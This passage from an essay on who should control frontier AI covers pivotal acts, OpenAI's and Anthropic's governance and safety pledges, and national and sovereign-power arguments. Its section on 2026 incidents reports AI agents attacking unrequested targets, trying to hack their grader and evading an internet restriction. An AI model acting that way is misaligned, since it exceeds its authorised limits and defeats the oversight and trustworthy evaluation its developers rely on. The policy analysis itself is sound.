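Being first does not keep the world safe for long if a careless company is six months behind. Some people have therefore concluded that the careful builder would have to use its AI to stop everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularized the term "pivotal act" for a single intervention of this kind. His usual example is a system that destroys all the world's advanced AI chips. He does not recommend this, but uses it to show how much power a pivotal act would require. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that any AI powerful enough to perform such an act would also be powerful enough to be dangerous, so nobody can avoid the safety problem by choosing a modest task.

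A company that carried out a pivotal act would hold the most concentrated form of control in this debate, because it would unilaterally decide what every government and laboratory on earth may build.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, objected in a 2022 essay that a company does harm even by intending to shut down its rivals by force, such as by hacking them or wrecking their hardware. Such a company has to recruit people who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions will notice and stop cooperating. As the company grows, its staff will also begin to distrust one another, because each has to wonder who is really committed to the plan and who will decide when to act. They are then likely to take risks with a system they have hardly tested.

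Critch also thinks that even if dangerous projects need stopping, it does not follow that the developer should stop them. The developer could instead show others what its system can do and let governments, which have more legitimacy, write and enforce the rules.

A defender would answer that governments may see the danger and still do nothing. Events in 2026 partly support this reply. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after AI agents attacked a real company that summer, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". But in June the same government had switched off two Anthropic models within hours of giving an order. It could stop a developer when it wanted to, so a company has a weaker excuse for doing so itself.

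### OpenAI's board and its Charter

OpenAI's founders tried to constrain the company by putting a nonprofit in charge. From 2019 the nonprofit's board controlled a commercial subsidiary and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, with the first investors limited to 100 times their investment. OpenAI said in 2023 that without a cap it might have an incentive to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

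On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it but giving no details. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also had a financial reason to want him back, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of some $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm that reviewed the affair concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a worry about product safety, so the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model. But it learned that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive gives a board little power when the staff and the main investor can take the company's work elsewhere.

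At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its October 2025 restructuring abolished the cap on returns and made the subsidiary a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee can still halt a release. At first, though, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

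OpenAI's statements of purpose changed along with its structure. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 without the Charter's promise to step aside. By then Anthropic, a rival founded for the sake of caution, was about level with OpenAI at the frontier, which is close to the situation the promise described. OpenAI could always have avoided keeping the promise, because OpenAI itself would have judged whether the rival's values were good enough. Altman had earlier asked which careful person should get to AGI first, but that April he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is to share it so that nobody has the ring.

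### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Anthropic's founders had OpenAI's structure in mind when they designed their safeguards. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees also choose new trustees, and recently appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

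A second special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and leaves all the public shareholders together with 49.9%. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

This arrangement protects the company well against impatient investors, but much less well against founders who lose their own caution. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and has to work through the board. The trust's majority on the board may also be smaller than it appears. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust needs the nominating committee's consent to appoint or remove one of the seven directors. The founders will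 probably control that committee, and KSL notes that Anthropic is using an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. They would therefore have a formal way to prevail, whereas OpenAI's staff and chief executive defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave.

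The trust has had no public test of that kind. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive. It could be very expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a company with bills that large cannot easily slow down for a year.

In September 2023 Anthropic also published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if a model's dangerous capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. Other leading companies then wrote similar policies, which is good evidence for the Race to the Top. But in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection before it had fully defined the fourth, although the original policy required it to do that first. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling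 on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson asked about this called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This follows from the argument for careful companies, because if the danger lies in letting less careful people get ahead, a careful company should not stop when it is only just in front. But in his November essay, which Lotz quotes, Amodei wrote that the American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", so a promise that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead will seldom apply to any of them.

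### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be taking a test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

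OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose founders relied most on the argument for careful builders, both lost control of agents in the same year. These incidents count against the claim that such companies are careful enough. They are weaker evidence about whether these companies are more careful than others, because the public knows about the incidents partly through the companies' own reports. A company that investigated less and published nothing would appear to have had fewer incidents.

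Both companies also delayed training or releases. OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after another agent had got around a restriction on its internet access. Reuters reported that it had also shelved a model due for release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

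OpenAI's pauses mostly followed something going wrong, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision, announced in November, to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve how it trains the model's behaviour. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 others are following. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the next one. No published commitment required the delay or the 14-day wait, and Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause within the previous year.

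Tech Trenches, a sceptical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original date and that Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough to resume. Smaller experiments continue, and new products came out on schedule in September and November. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, describing it as a business risk, before presenting it to the public as leadership on safety. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

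On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7%. A sceptic will say that the delay was good publicity, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day. A believer in the Race to the Top could welcome the rise, because rivals are more likely to copy caution if investors reward it. Either way, a delay that investors like is weak evidence of what the company would do if caution were costly, and the months without Mythos are better evidence.

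Outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts. In September Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had Anthropic laptops, desks and access to internal systems, though they cannot see the models' designs. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what reviewers could publish, and they still choose the reviewers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says the original promise has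 "not entirely survived contact with reality".

Even so, six outsiders with access to internal systems could notice whether a training run has started. The embedded evaluators are the most useful safeguard either company has adopted, because they do not depend on the founders staying cautious. Their weakness is that no law yet requires Anthropic to keep them.

### Would somebody else build it?

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist called George, who is offered a job in a laboratory for chemical and biological weapons. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would do the research more enthusiastically. Williams used the case to ask whether only good consequences matter in such a choice. Many people would still tell George to take the job.

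The founders of an AI company are in a different position from George, who would keep the other man out of an existing post by taking it. Their company leaves all its rivals operating and adds another laboratory, which competes with them for staff and customers and shows them what is possible.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that without the careful company, whoever first builds very powerful AI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. The careful company would have only a 5% chance, and if it joins in, it has a 30% chance of being first. If nothing else changes, the total risk falls:

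0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% = 12%

If the extra competition makes the others hurry and their risk rises to 20%, the total becomes 15.5%, and the company has made matters slightly worse. If they copy its methods instead and their risk falls to 10%, the total is 8.5%. In this example, the company's effect on its rivals can matter more than its own caution.

Amodei accepts that the harmful effect exists, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it also works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and could have had much of the good influence from second place. The software designer Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, had complained that the company's 2023 statement hardly discussed its incentives or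 its effect on other laboratories. The later essays discuss both, but they offer anecdotes about recruitment, and a sceptic would want an estimate of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because Anthropic exists.

The industry's history suggests that fear of rivals has partly created more of them. Altman wanted an alternative to Google in 2015, Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Restraint by one company also did not prevent a race. Anthropic chose not to release an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google and others hurried to catch up. This supports the claim that someone else would have gone ahead, though OpenAI's founders had set it up to be the careful company.

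"It will be built anyway" can mean that AI of this kind will exist one day, or that it will exist at about the same time whatever one company does. The first is probably true. The second is much less certain in 2026. Alberto judges that two American companies dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, and both slowed down, powerful AI would come later. In June Anthropic said it would support a pause if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms, as Fortune (2026) reported. Under such a condition, each company can truthfully say that the others have not agreed.

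Amodei now answers mainly by pointing to China. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Mowshowitz thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei's other reasons for continuing are that he expects AI to bring great benefits and believes it can be built safely. If he would continue for those reasons even if everyone else stopped, his case would depend on whether he is right about safety.

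## The argument from national greatness

Amodei's main reason for rejecting a pause is that he does not want an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first. That is a reason for one nation to lead, whichever company does the work. People who believe in national greatness go further and make it a case for central direction:

1. A nation should be great.
2. Today a nation can be great only if it leads in a certain technology.
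3. Companies pursuing their own profit will not secure that lead.
4. Therefore the national government should direct the technology, either itself or through firms that it chooses.

Some people value national greatness as a means, because they expect a technically advanced nation to be richer and harder to attack. If that is the only reason to value it, buying a good foreign machine is often as sensible as building one. Others value greatness as an end, because they think a large shared achievement gives citizens a common purpose. On this view, landing on the Moon may be worth the money even if nobody finds a use for it.

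### Wealth and security: Hamilton and List

Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury Secretary, treated technology as a means to national wealth, independence and security. In his *Report on Manufactures* (1791), he argued that all three depended on industry and reminded Congress how badly the country had lacked supplies during the War of Independence. He proposed tariffs, subsidies and rewards for inventors. Congress passed most of the tariffs but ignored the subsidies.

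Hamilton also helped found a private company, with special privileges from New Jersey, to build a manufacturing town at the falls of the Passaic River. The company's governor ruined himself by speculating in 1792, and the company gave up manufacturing within about five years. The town, Paterson, prospered later, when the company leased its water power to other firms.

Friedrich List, a German economist who had lived in exile in Pennsylvania, developed the idea into a theory in *The National System of Political Economy* (1841). He thought the power to produce wealth mattered more than wealth itself, so a country should accept higher prices for a while to learn an industry. He complained that Britain had grown rich behind tariffs and was now kicking away the ladder it had climbed by preaching free trade. List wanted tariffs to end once a country had caught up, and he did not recommend them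 for tropical countries, which he thought should stick to farming.

These arguments support building a national industry, but not giving one holder control of it. A tariff, for example, helps any domestic firm that enters the business. A government that wants to pick a single firm, or to run the industry itself, also has to show that competition at home would fail.

### Common purpose: Croly, Brooks and Kristol

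Herbert Croly, an American journalist, took that further step in *The Promise of American Life* (1909). He doubted that good institutions and "the vigorous individual pursuit of private ends" would be enough to fulfil the nation's promise (quoted in Reason's *"National Greatness" or Conservative Malaise?*). He wanted Congress to repeal the main antitrust law, accept very large companies and regulate them for national purposes. Croly influenced Theodore Roosevelt. In 1997 two conservative journalists, David Brooks and William Kristol, took Roosevelt and Hamilton as models, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Summons to National Greatness?*

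Brooks began his own essay, now on the Washington Examiner's site as *A Return to National Greatness* (1997), with the Library of Congress. Americans finished its ornate main building in 1897, after a depression in which unemployment peaked at 17%. Brooks admired their confidence and feared, as Tocqueville had, that democratic citizens who think only of their private business will lose their ambition. He wanted the federal government to take on national missions, as it had with the highway system and space exploration. "It almost doesn't matter what great task government sets for itself," he wrote, so long as it does something tangible and does it well. He added that "energetic government is good for its own sake".

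Brooks treats national greatness almost purely as an end in itself, which creates a problem for anyone who wants to apply his argument to AI. If nearly any task will do, there is no reason to choose a dangerous one, since building a library would unite people at much less risk. Brooks wrote that American purpose "can find its voice only in Washington", but he also noted that the government had sometimes only named a goal or removed obstacles, and had left the work to others.

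Kristol and Brooks made the case together that September in the *Wall Street Journal*, writing that "Wishing to be left alone isn't a governing doctrine." National Review (2001) later recalled the line, with the jibe that the two men made up about half of the movement. Libertarian critics replied in the same newspaper ten days later, in a piece that Reason reprints. They wrote that a government looking for a big project might as well sponsor a trip to Neptune. They argued that Americans would achieve more if the government taxed, spent and regulated less, because nobody can know in advance which experiments in science or business will succeed. They also denied that people needed central direction to feel American.

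By 2012 the Cato Institute was describing the national greatness movement as over, though a contributor to The American Conservative says Brooks's essay made him a national conservative before national conservatism had a name.

### French reactors and China's "whole-nation system"

French governments after 1945 wanted both prestige and material power from their nuclear programme. Engineers and officials compared reactors to the nation's great monuments, and they also wanted plutonium and electricity. The historian Gabrielle Hecht called her study of the programme *The Radiance of France* (1998) because the French word *rayonnement* means both radiation and the spread of a country's influence.

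Two state bodies pursued these goals differently. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Charles de Gaulle had founded in 1945, built reactors at Marcoule that were suited to producing plutonium for weapons. Électricité de France, the nationalized power company, designed its reactors at Chinon mainly to generate electricity. Both used natural uranium, so France did not have to depend on American enriched fuel. Hecht shows that engineers made political choices through these designs. The commission's leaders began preparing for large-scale plutonium production before any government had formally decided to build a bomb.

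In 1969, a few months after de Gaulle resigned, his successor gave up the French reactor design because the power company expected American-designed reactors to be cheaper. After the oil shock of 1973, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge reactor-building programme without a vote in parliament. By about 2000, France had 58 reactors, which supplied roughly three-quarters of its electricity. The programme began with a licence from Westinghouse, an American company, and its results are among the best any government has had from directing a technology. Someone who values national greatness as a means can welcome those results, but many of the engineers who had worked on the French design saw the switch to an American one as a national defeat.

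Since 2012, Xi Jinping has made the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" the Chinese Communist Party's central goal. The phrase recalls the century in which foreign powers repeatedly defeated a technologically weaker China, and officials often say that the backward get beaten. Technological strength is supposed to protect the country and restore its proper place in the world.

Under what Chinese leaders call the whole-nation system, the party picks a goal, and ministries, laboratories and state companies put people and money into it. The leaders' model for this is the effort that produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. Xi's "new" whole-nation system gives markets and private firms a larger role, but the party still sets the goals.

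China's record in computer chips is mixed. A national investment fund started in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and its third round in 2024 had 344 billion. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor despite American export controls. But a chip factory in Wuhan failed before it made anything to sell, although local backers had announced an investment of more than 100 billion yuan. In 2022 the authorities investigated several of the national fund's managers for corruption.

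China did better in electric cars, where the government paid generous subsidies but dozens of manufacturers competed for customers. The law professor Aaron Voloj Dessauer recalls in *America's Discontent with Democracy* how DeepSeek's R1 AI model alarmed Americans in early 2025. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and no ministry had chosen it as a national champion.

### From a moral debt to a new Manhattan Project

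The best-known recent American version comes from Palantir, a company that sells data and AI software to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. Its chief executive, Alexander Karp, made an early form of the case in a newspaper essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (2023). He and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska expanded it in *The Technological Republic* (2025). In April 2026 Palantir posted 22 points from the book under the title *The Technological Republic, in brief*. The post had 32 million views within days, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

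The points jump about, but the central argument runs roughly like this:

1. The American state made Silicon Valley possible.
2. Its engineers therefore owe the country a debt and should help to defend it.
3. Military power in this century will depend on AI.
4. Rivals will build AI weapons whatever Americans do.
5. So American engineers should build them for the United States.
6. So the United States and its allies should start a new Manhattan Project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, and keep exclusive control of the most advanced military AI.

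Karp and Zamiska's history is largely right. They point out that for a time after the Second World War, all the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County, in what is now Silicon Valley. The Air Force supported J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper on how people and computers might work together, and a defence research agency paid for the precursors of the internet.

A debt to the public, however, does not determine how an engineer should repay it. The book complains that talented people neglected medicine and education to build apps, so an engineer who works on vaccines could claim to be repaying the debt. An extract published by the Free Press makes a better argument, that engineers who refuse military work enjoy a peace that depends on the same military's threat of force. It seems unfair to accept protection and leave the whole burden to others. The book applies this to everyone,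 and suggests that the country consider universal national service so that all share the risk of war. But a citizen who owes a share of that burden does not have to believe that every weapon or war is right. Dessauer, who admires the book, observes that it does not fully explore the tension between duty and conscience, though he thinks it leaves readers asking when refusing to cooperate with the government might itself be patriotic.

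The extract criticizes the Pentagon for requesting only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about 0.2% of its proposed budget. That may well have been too little. Palantir's claim that "the atomic age is ending" is much more doubtful, since governments with nuclear weapons still rely on them to deter attack and are not giving them up.

The claim that rivals will not wait resembles the AI founders' claim that somebody will build the technology anyway. Google's experience gives it some support. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse surveillance images. Google declined to renew the contract, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Palantir took over the work, so the protest changed who built the system without stopping it. However, a foreign government that would not stop on its own might still accept a limit that also bound the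 United States, a possibility that the claim "They will proceed" excludes without an argument.

A duty to serve the nation does not by itself justify central direction. An engineer can agree to help defend the country and still want many companies to compete for the army's business. The case for a new Manhattan Project depends on two further claims, that the market will not build what the nation needs and that advanced military AI has to stay in few hands. The evidence offered for the first is the contrast between the missiles of the 1950s and the photo-sharing apps of the 2010s. Less argument is offered for the second. Common Dreams, a left-wing site, quotes the call to "retain exclusive control" of the most sophisticated battlefield AI and objects that it comes with no explanation of how to do so. The US monopoly on nuclear weapons that followed the original Manhattan Project lasted four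 years.

Palantir's own history counts against central direction, because a central buyer chose badly and outside competitors corrected the mistake. Dessauer recounts that American special forces in Afghanistan preferred Palantir's software for detecting explosives, but senior Pentagon officials repeatedly chose a worse system from a large contractor. The military began to consider commercial products seriously only after Palantir and SpaceX sued the government.

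Karp and Zamiska could answer that they want the state to set the goals and companies to choose the methods. Karp does not want the state to own the companies. Fortune reports that in March 2026 he warned technology executives that if they took away white-collar jobs and also failed the military, they would bring about the "nationalization of our technology". In a 2025 extract published by Semafor, he and Zamiska call for a "more intimate collaboration". If that collaboration also had exclusive control of the best military AI, the companies inside it would have few competitors left to correct their mistakes.

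### Whose purpose, and whose profit?

Palantir makes much of its money from the kind of work that Karp and Zamiska call a duty. In *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics, calls their book little more than a recruitment brochure. The public-administration scholar Don Moynihan observes in *Power without accountability* that Palantir would earn more from an AI arms race than from AI regulation, and more from military force than from diplomacy.

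Karp had already claimed, in an interview with *Wired*, that Palantir put principle before profit by refusing to work with China and Russia. Moynihan reasonably asks how a security company could have won American government contracts while working for America's main adversaries. Karp has also said that "the patriotism will make you rich", according to Gizmodo. In their preface, he and Zamiska admit that mixing business with national purpose makes many people uneasy, but argue that people who build important technology have a responsibility to state and defend their views. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks executives should keep quiet, but it does not remove the conflict of interest, so readers have reason to want independent evidence of how urgently the customer needs the product.

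Palantir's twenty-first point, that some cultures have "produced wonders" while others are "regressive and harmful", provoked the most anger. It doesn't name any of these cultures. The claim sounded worse coming from Palantir because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, the US immigration agency had given the company a $30 million no-bid contract for an AI platform that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. DW's *Palantir* (2026) quotes Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, who called the post "Technofascism pure!" and urged Europeans to divest from the company.

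The authors defend ranking cultures by saying that a new dogma forbids any criticism of them. In the Semafor extract they deny that they want a "thin and shallow patriotism", and say that Americans should hold their country to a higher standard than others. But their argument needs only the narrower claim that some governments would be more dangerous than others with AI weapons, because they jail their critics or ignore their courts. People can check that claim and revise it when a government changes. Ranking cultures also makes the project harder to carry out, because the project depends on allies who may object to being ranked.

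Their account of democracy is thin. They write in the book's opening chapter that the public will forgive a ruling class for a great deal if it delivers economic growth and security. This treats legitimacy as something rulers earn through results, a standard that an efficient dictatorship might meet. The writer John Ganz, whom Moynihan quotes, reads the book as a proposal for Silicon Valley to merge with or acquire the US government.

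Ganz's reading omits some of what Palantir posted. According to the 22 points, the country should be able to keep debating military action abroad while giving its soldiers the best equipment, so the decision to fight would still be political. Universal service would also make the children of the powerful share the danger. However, several of the points call for more public leniency toward people in public life, and Moynihan objects that public criticism is itself a form of accountability. Dessauer also notes that the argument calls for a shared national vision without fully setting one out. If citizens have not agreed on a purpose, the people who direct the technology will probably supply their own.

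### Do directed national projects deliver?

Supporters of national projects usually point to Apollo. President John F. Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, and American astronauts landed in July 1969. The space-policy analyst Casey Dreier calculated that the programme cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $257 billion in 2020 dollars. Two computer projects in later decades, one in France and one in Japan, were much less successful.

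| Project | Public money | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, United States, 1961–72 | $25.8 billion | Land people on the Moon by 1970 | Six landings, the first in 1969 |
| Plan Calcul, France, 1966–75 | Roughly $100 million in the first five years | An independent French computer industry | The main company merged with an American-linked rival |
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | About 54 billion yen, or $400 million | Computers that reason with stored knowledge | Working prototypes, almost no commercial use |

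De Gaulle's government began Plan Calcul to escape American control of computing. General Electric had bought control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, and the American government had held up the sale of powerful computers that French weapons scientists wanted. Officials merged several smaller firms into a national champion, CII. It built respectable machines, but IBM had spent about $5 billion on its System/360, some fifty times the French aid, and customers outside the public sector mostly kept buying American computers. In 1975 a new government merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, making an American company a partner in the business.

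The plan's most valuable product may have been Cyclades, a network that Louis Pouzin's team built at a research institute the plan had created. Its method of sending data influenced the designers of the internet. But the government cut its funding in the late 1970s, and the state telephone authority preferred its own system.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry made a different mistake. It brought together eight large electronics companies to build machines that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored facts. Researchers built the machines and wrote good software for them. But by 1992, ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that few people wanted special hardware, and most AI researchers had moved on to other methods. The ministry offered to give the software away.

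Apollo differed from both computer projects because the government was the only customer. NASA had a fixed goal and did not have to sell its spacecraft, and Congress gave it more than 4% of the federal budget at the peak. The French and Japanese projects had to satisfy buyers while foreign competitors kept improving their own products. China's whole-nation system shows a similar pattern, with early success in bombs and satellites and more trouble with chips. The French reactor programme also fits, because a state monopoly bought every reactor. These cases are too few to show how often national projects succeed, but they suggest that success is more likely when the state is the only customer.

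Frontier AI looks more like the computer industry than the Moon program, because the best methods change quickly and customers can switch. A government might do well as the only buyer of one particular military system, but if it tried to choose the best general approach to AI for the next ten years, it would be taking the same gamble as the Japanese ministry. It is also not obvious that private companies will spend too little. Dessauer mentions Stargate, a plan that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025 to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. If they spend it all, Stargate will cost about twice as much as Apollo did, adjusted for inflation.

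Apollo is also the best test of whether a great project gives citizens a common purpose, and its record on this is weaker. The historian Roger Launius reviewed opinion polls from the 1960s and found that most Americans did not think the programme was worth its cost, except around the time of the first landing. The day before Apollo 11 took off, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought poor families to the launch site to protest. Many people who objected to the cost may have felt proud later, and Brooks could fairly count that as support for his argument, but the project did not unite them while the work was going on.

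### When every nation wants to be first

In a recording from November 1962, Kennedy tells the head of NASA that he is "not that interested in space" and that the point of the spending is to beat the Russians. Economists call this kind of rank a positional good, because its value depends on what other people have. Fred Hirsch, who introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), compared it to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. If one nation rises from second to first, another must fall from first. The investment firm a16z titled a talk by Karp *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026), and the race is zero-sum as far as rank is concerned.

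Suppose two equally capable nations both accept the argument. For each nation, leading is worth 10, trailing is worth −10, and being level is worth 0. A national programme costs 4.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Nation holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Nation builds** | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

Each nation does better by building, whatever its rival does. But when both build, they end up level, as they were before, and each has lost 4, even though advisers in both capitals gave sound advice. Japan set off something similar when it announced its Fifth Generation project. The British government responded with the Alvey programme and the US Defense Department with its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly for fear of falling behind in a race to build machines that, in the end, very few people wanted.

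The result changes if the technology is also useful in itself. Suppose each programme brings its own country cures and cheaper energy worth 6. When both build, each nation now gains 2, although neither has moved ahead. A defender of national projects can therefore accept that rank is positional and still support them for their other benefits. But a rival's success is then not a loss, and may be a gain if its discoveries spread, so the defender has less reason to insist on secrecy or exclusive control.

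Shared achievement should in principle avoid the problem, since many countries can be proud of their libraries, but people tend to measure achievements against their neighbours'. The congressmen Brooks praised wanted the most glorious library on earth, and some toured Europe to inspect rival libraries.

Another difficulty is that the argument would support rival countries equally if everyone accepted it. "Our nation should lead, because our rivals will not wait" gives a Chinese engineer the same reason to help China that it gives an American engineer to help the United States. It gives someone from a third country no reason to prefer either. Dessauer reports that Karp and Zamiska ask whether the reader would rather live under a world order dominated by the United States or by China. Many people outside both countries would choose the United States, but they would be judging how each government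 treats people, and could change their minds if that changed. They might also prefer that no country dominated.

Security, unlike rank, does not always require being first. De Gaulle wanted enough nuclear weapons that an attacker would lose more than France was worth to it, and he never tried to match the Soviet arsenal. French governments have kept a force of a few hundred warheads on that reasoning. Whether AI allows a similar policy depends on how much a small lead matters. If a country that is six months behind can still defend itself, its government can aim for enough capability to do that without trying to take the lead.

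## The argument that no private party may rival the state

A government could give up on leading the world in AI and still refuse to let a company at home become more powerful than it is. The argument from sovereign power is about who has the last word within a country:

1. A society needs a final authority that can make everyone in its territory obey the law.
2. A private party that controls a powerful enough technology could defy that authority.
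3. Frontier AI is such a technology, or soon will be.
4. Therefore the state must control frontier AI.

A state can control a technology by licensing it (as it does explosives), dictating how people use it, or taking over the companies that make it. The premises support licensing fairly easily, but some people who accept them want the state to go much further.

### Hobbes, Weber and Schmitt

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars. He reasoned that people with no common power over them will fight even if few of them are wicked, because each has to fear that the others will strike first. They can escape this by agreeing to obey one person or assembly with enough force to make everybody keep their promises. Hobbes thought dividing this power would bring the war back. Among the diseases of a state he listed towns rich enough to pay for their own army,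 and great numbers of corporations, which he compared to "wormes in the entrayles of a naturall man". He mainly meant chartered towns, but the worry applies easily to a company with a powerful AI.

Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. A government that could not stop a company from attacking its citizens would therefore lose its claim to be obeyed. This is why followers of Hobbes worry about what a company could do, even if it has done nothing wrong.

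In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. He was describing states, not arguing that they deserve the monopoly. He allowed that others may use force where the state permits it, so neither a licensed bodyguard nor a company that builds tanks for the army breaks the monopoly. His definition therefore supports state regulation of weapons makers, but not state ownership of them.

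The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign in *Political Theology* (1922) as whoever decides on the exception, an emergency in which normal law no longer applies. No constitution can list every emergency in advance, so somebody has to judge when one has arrived. The point has some force for AI, because a legislature may take two years to define a dangerous model, and the definition may be out of date by then. But in Schmitt's theory nobody can overrule the person who declares the emergency. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and a year later he defended Hitler's murder of political rivals as the act of a leader protecting the law. A constitution can deal with emergencies more safely by letting the executive act first and requiring the legislature's approval soon afterwards.

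### Yarvin's chief executive and Locke's lions

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007, claims that undivided authority also governs better. He would run a country like a company, under a chief executive whom shareholders could replace but no legislature or court could obstruct. He argues that companies run this way make excellent computers, while governments with divided powers waste effort on internal fights and make it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the results.

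Yarvin has a point about blame, but companies make good computers partly because customers can buy from someone else and courts can hold the maker to its contracts. Many companies also fail, and a society can survive that more easily than the failure of its government. Yarvin saw some of this difficulty and proposed a world of many small states that residents could leave, with cryptographic locks on the weapons so that shareholders could disarm a disobedient chief executive. These safeguards would be of little use if one state had much better AI than its neighbours, or if its ruler controlled the people who maintained the locks.

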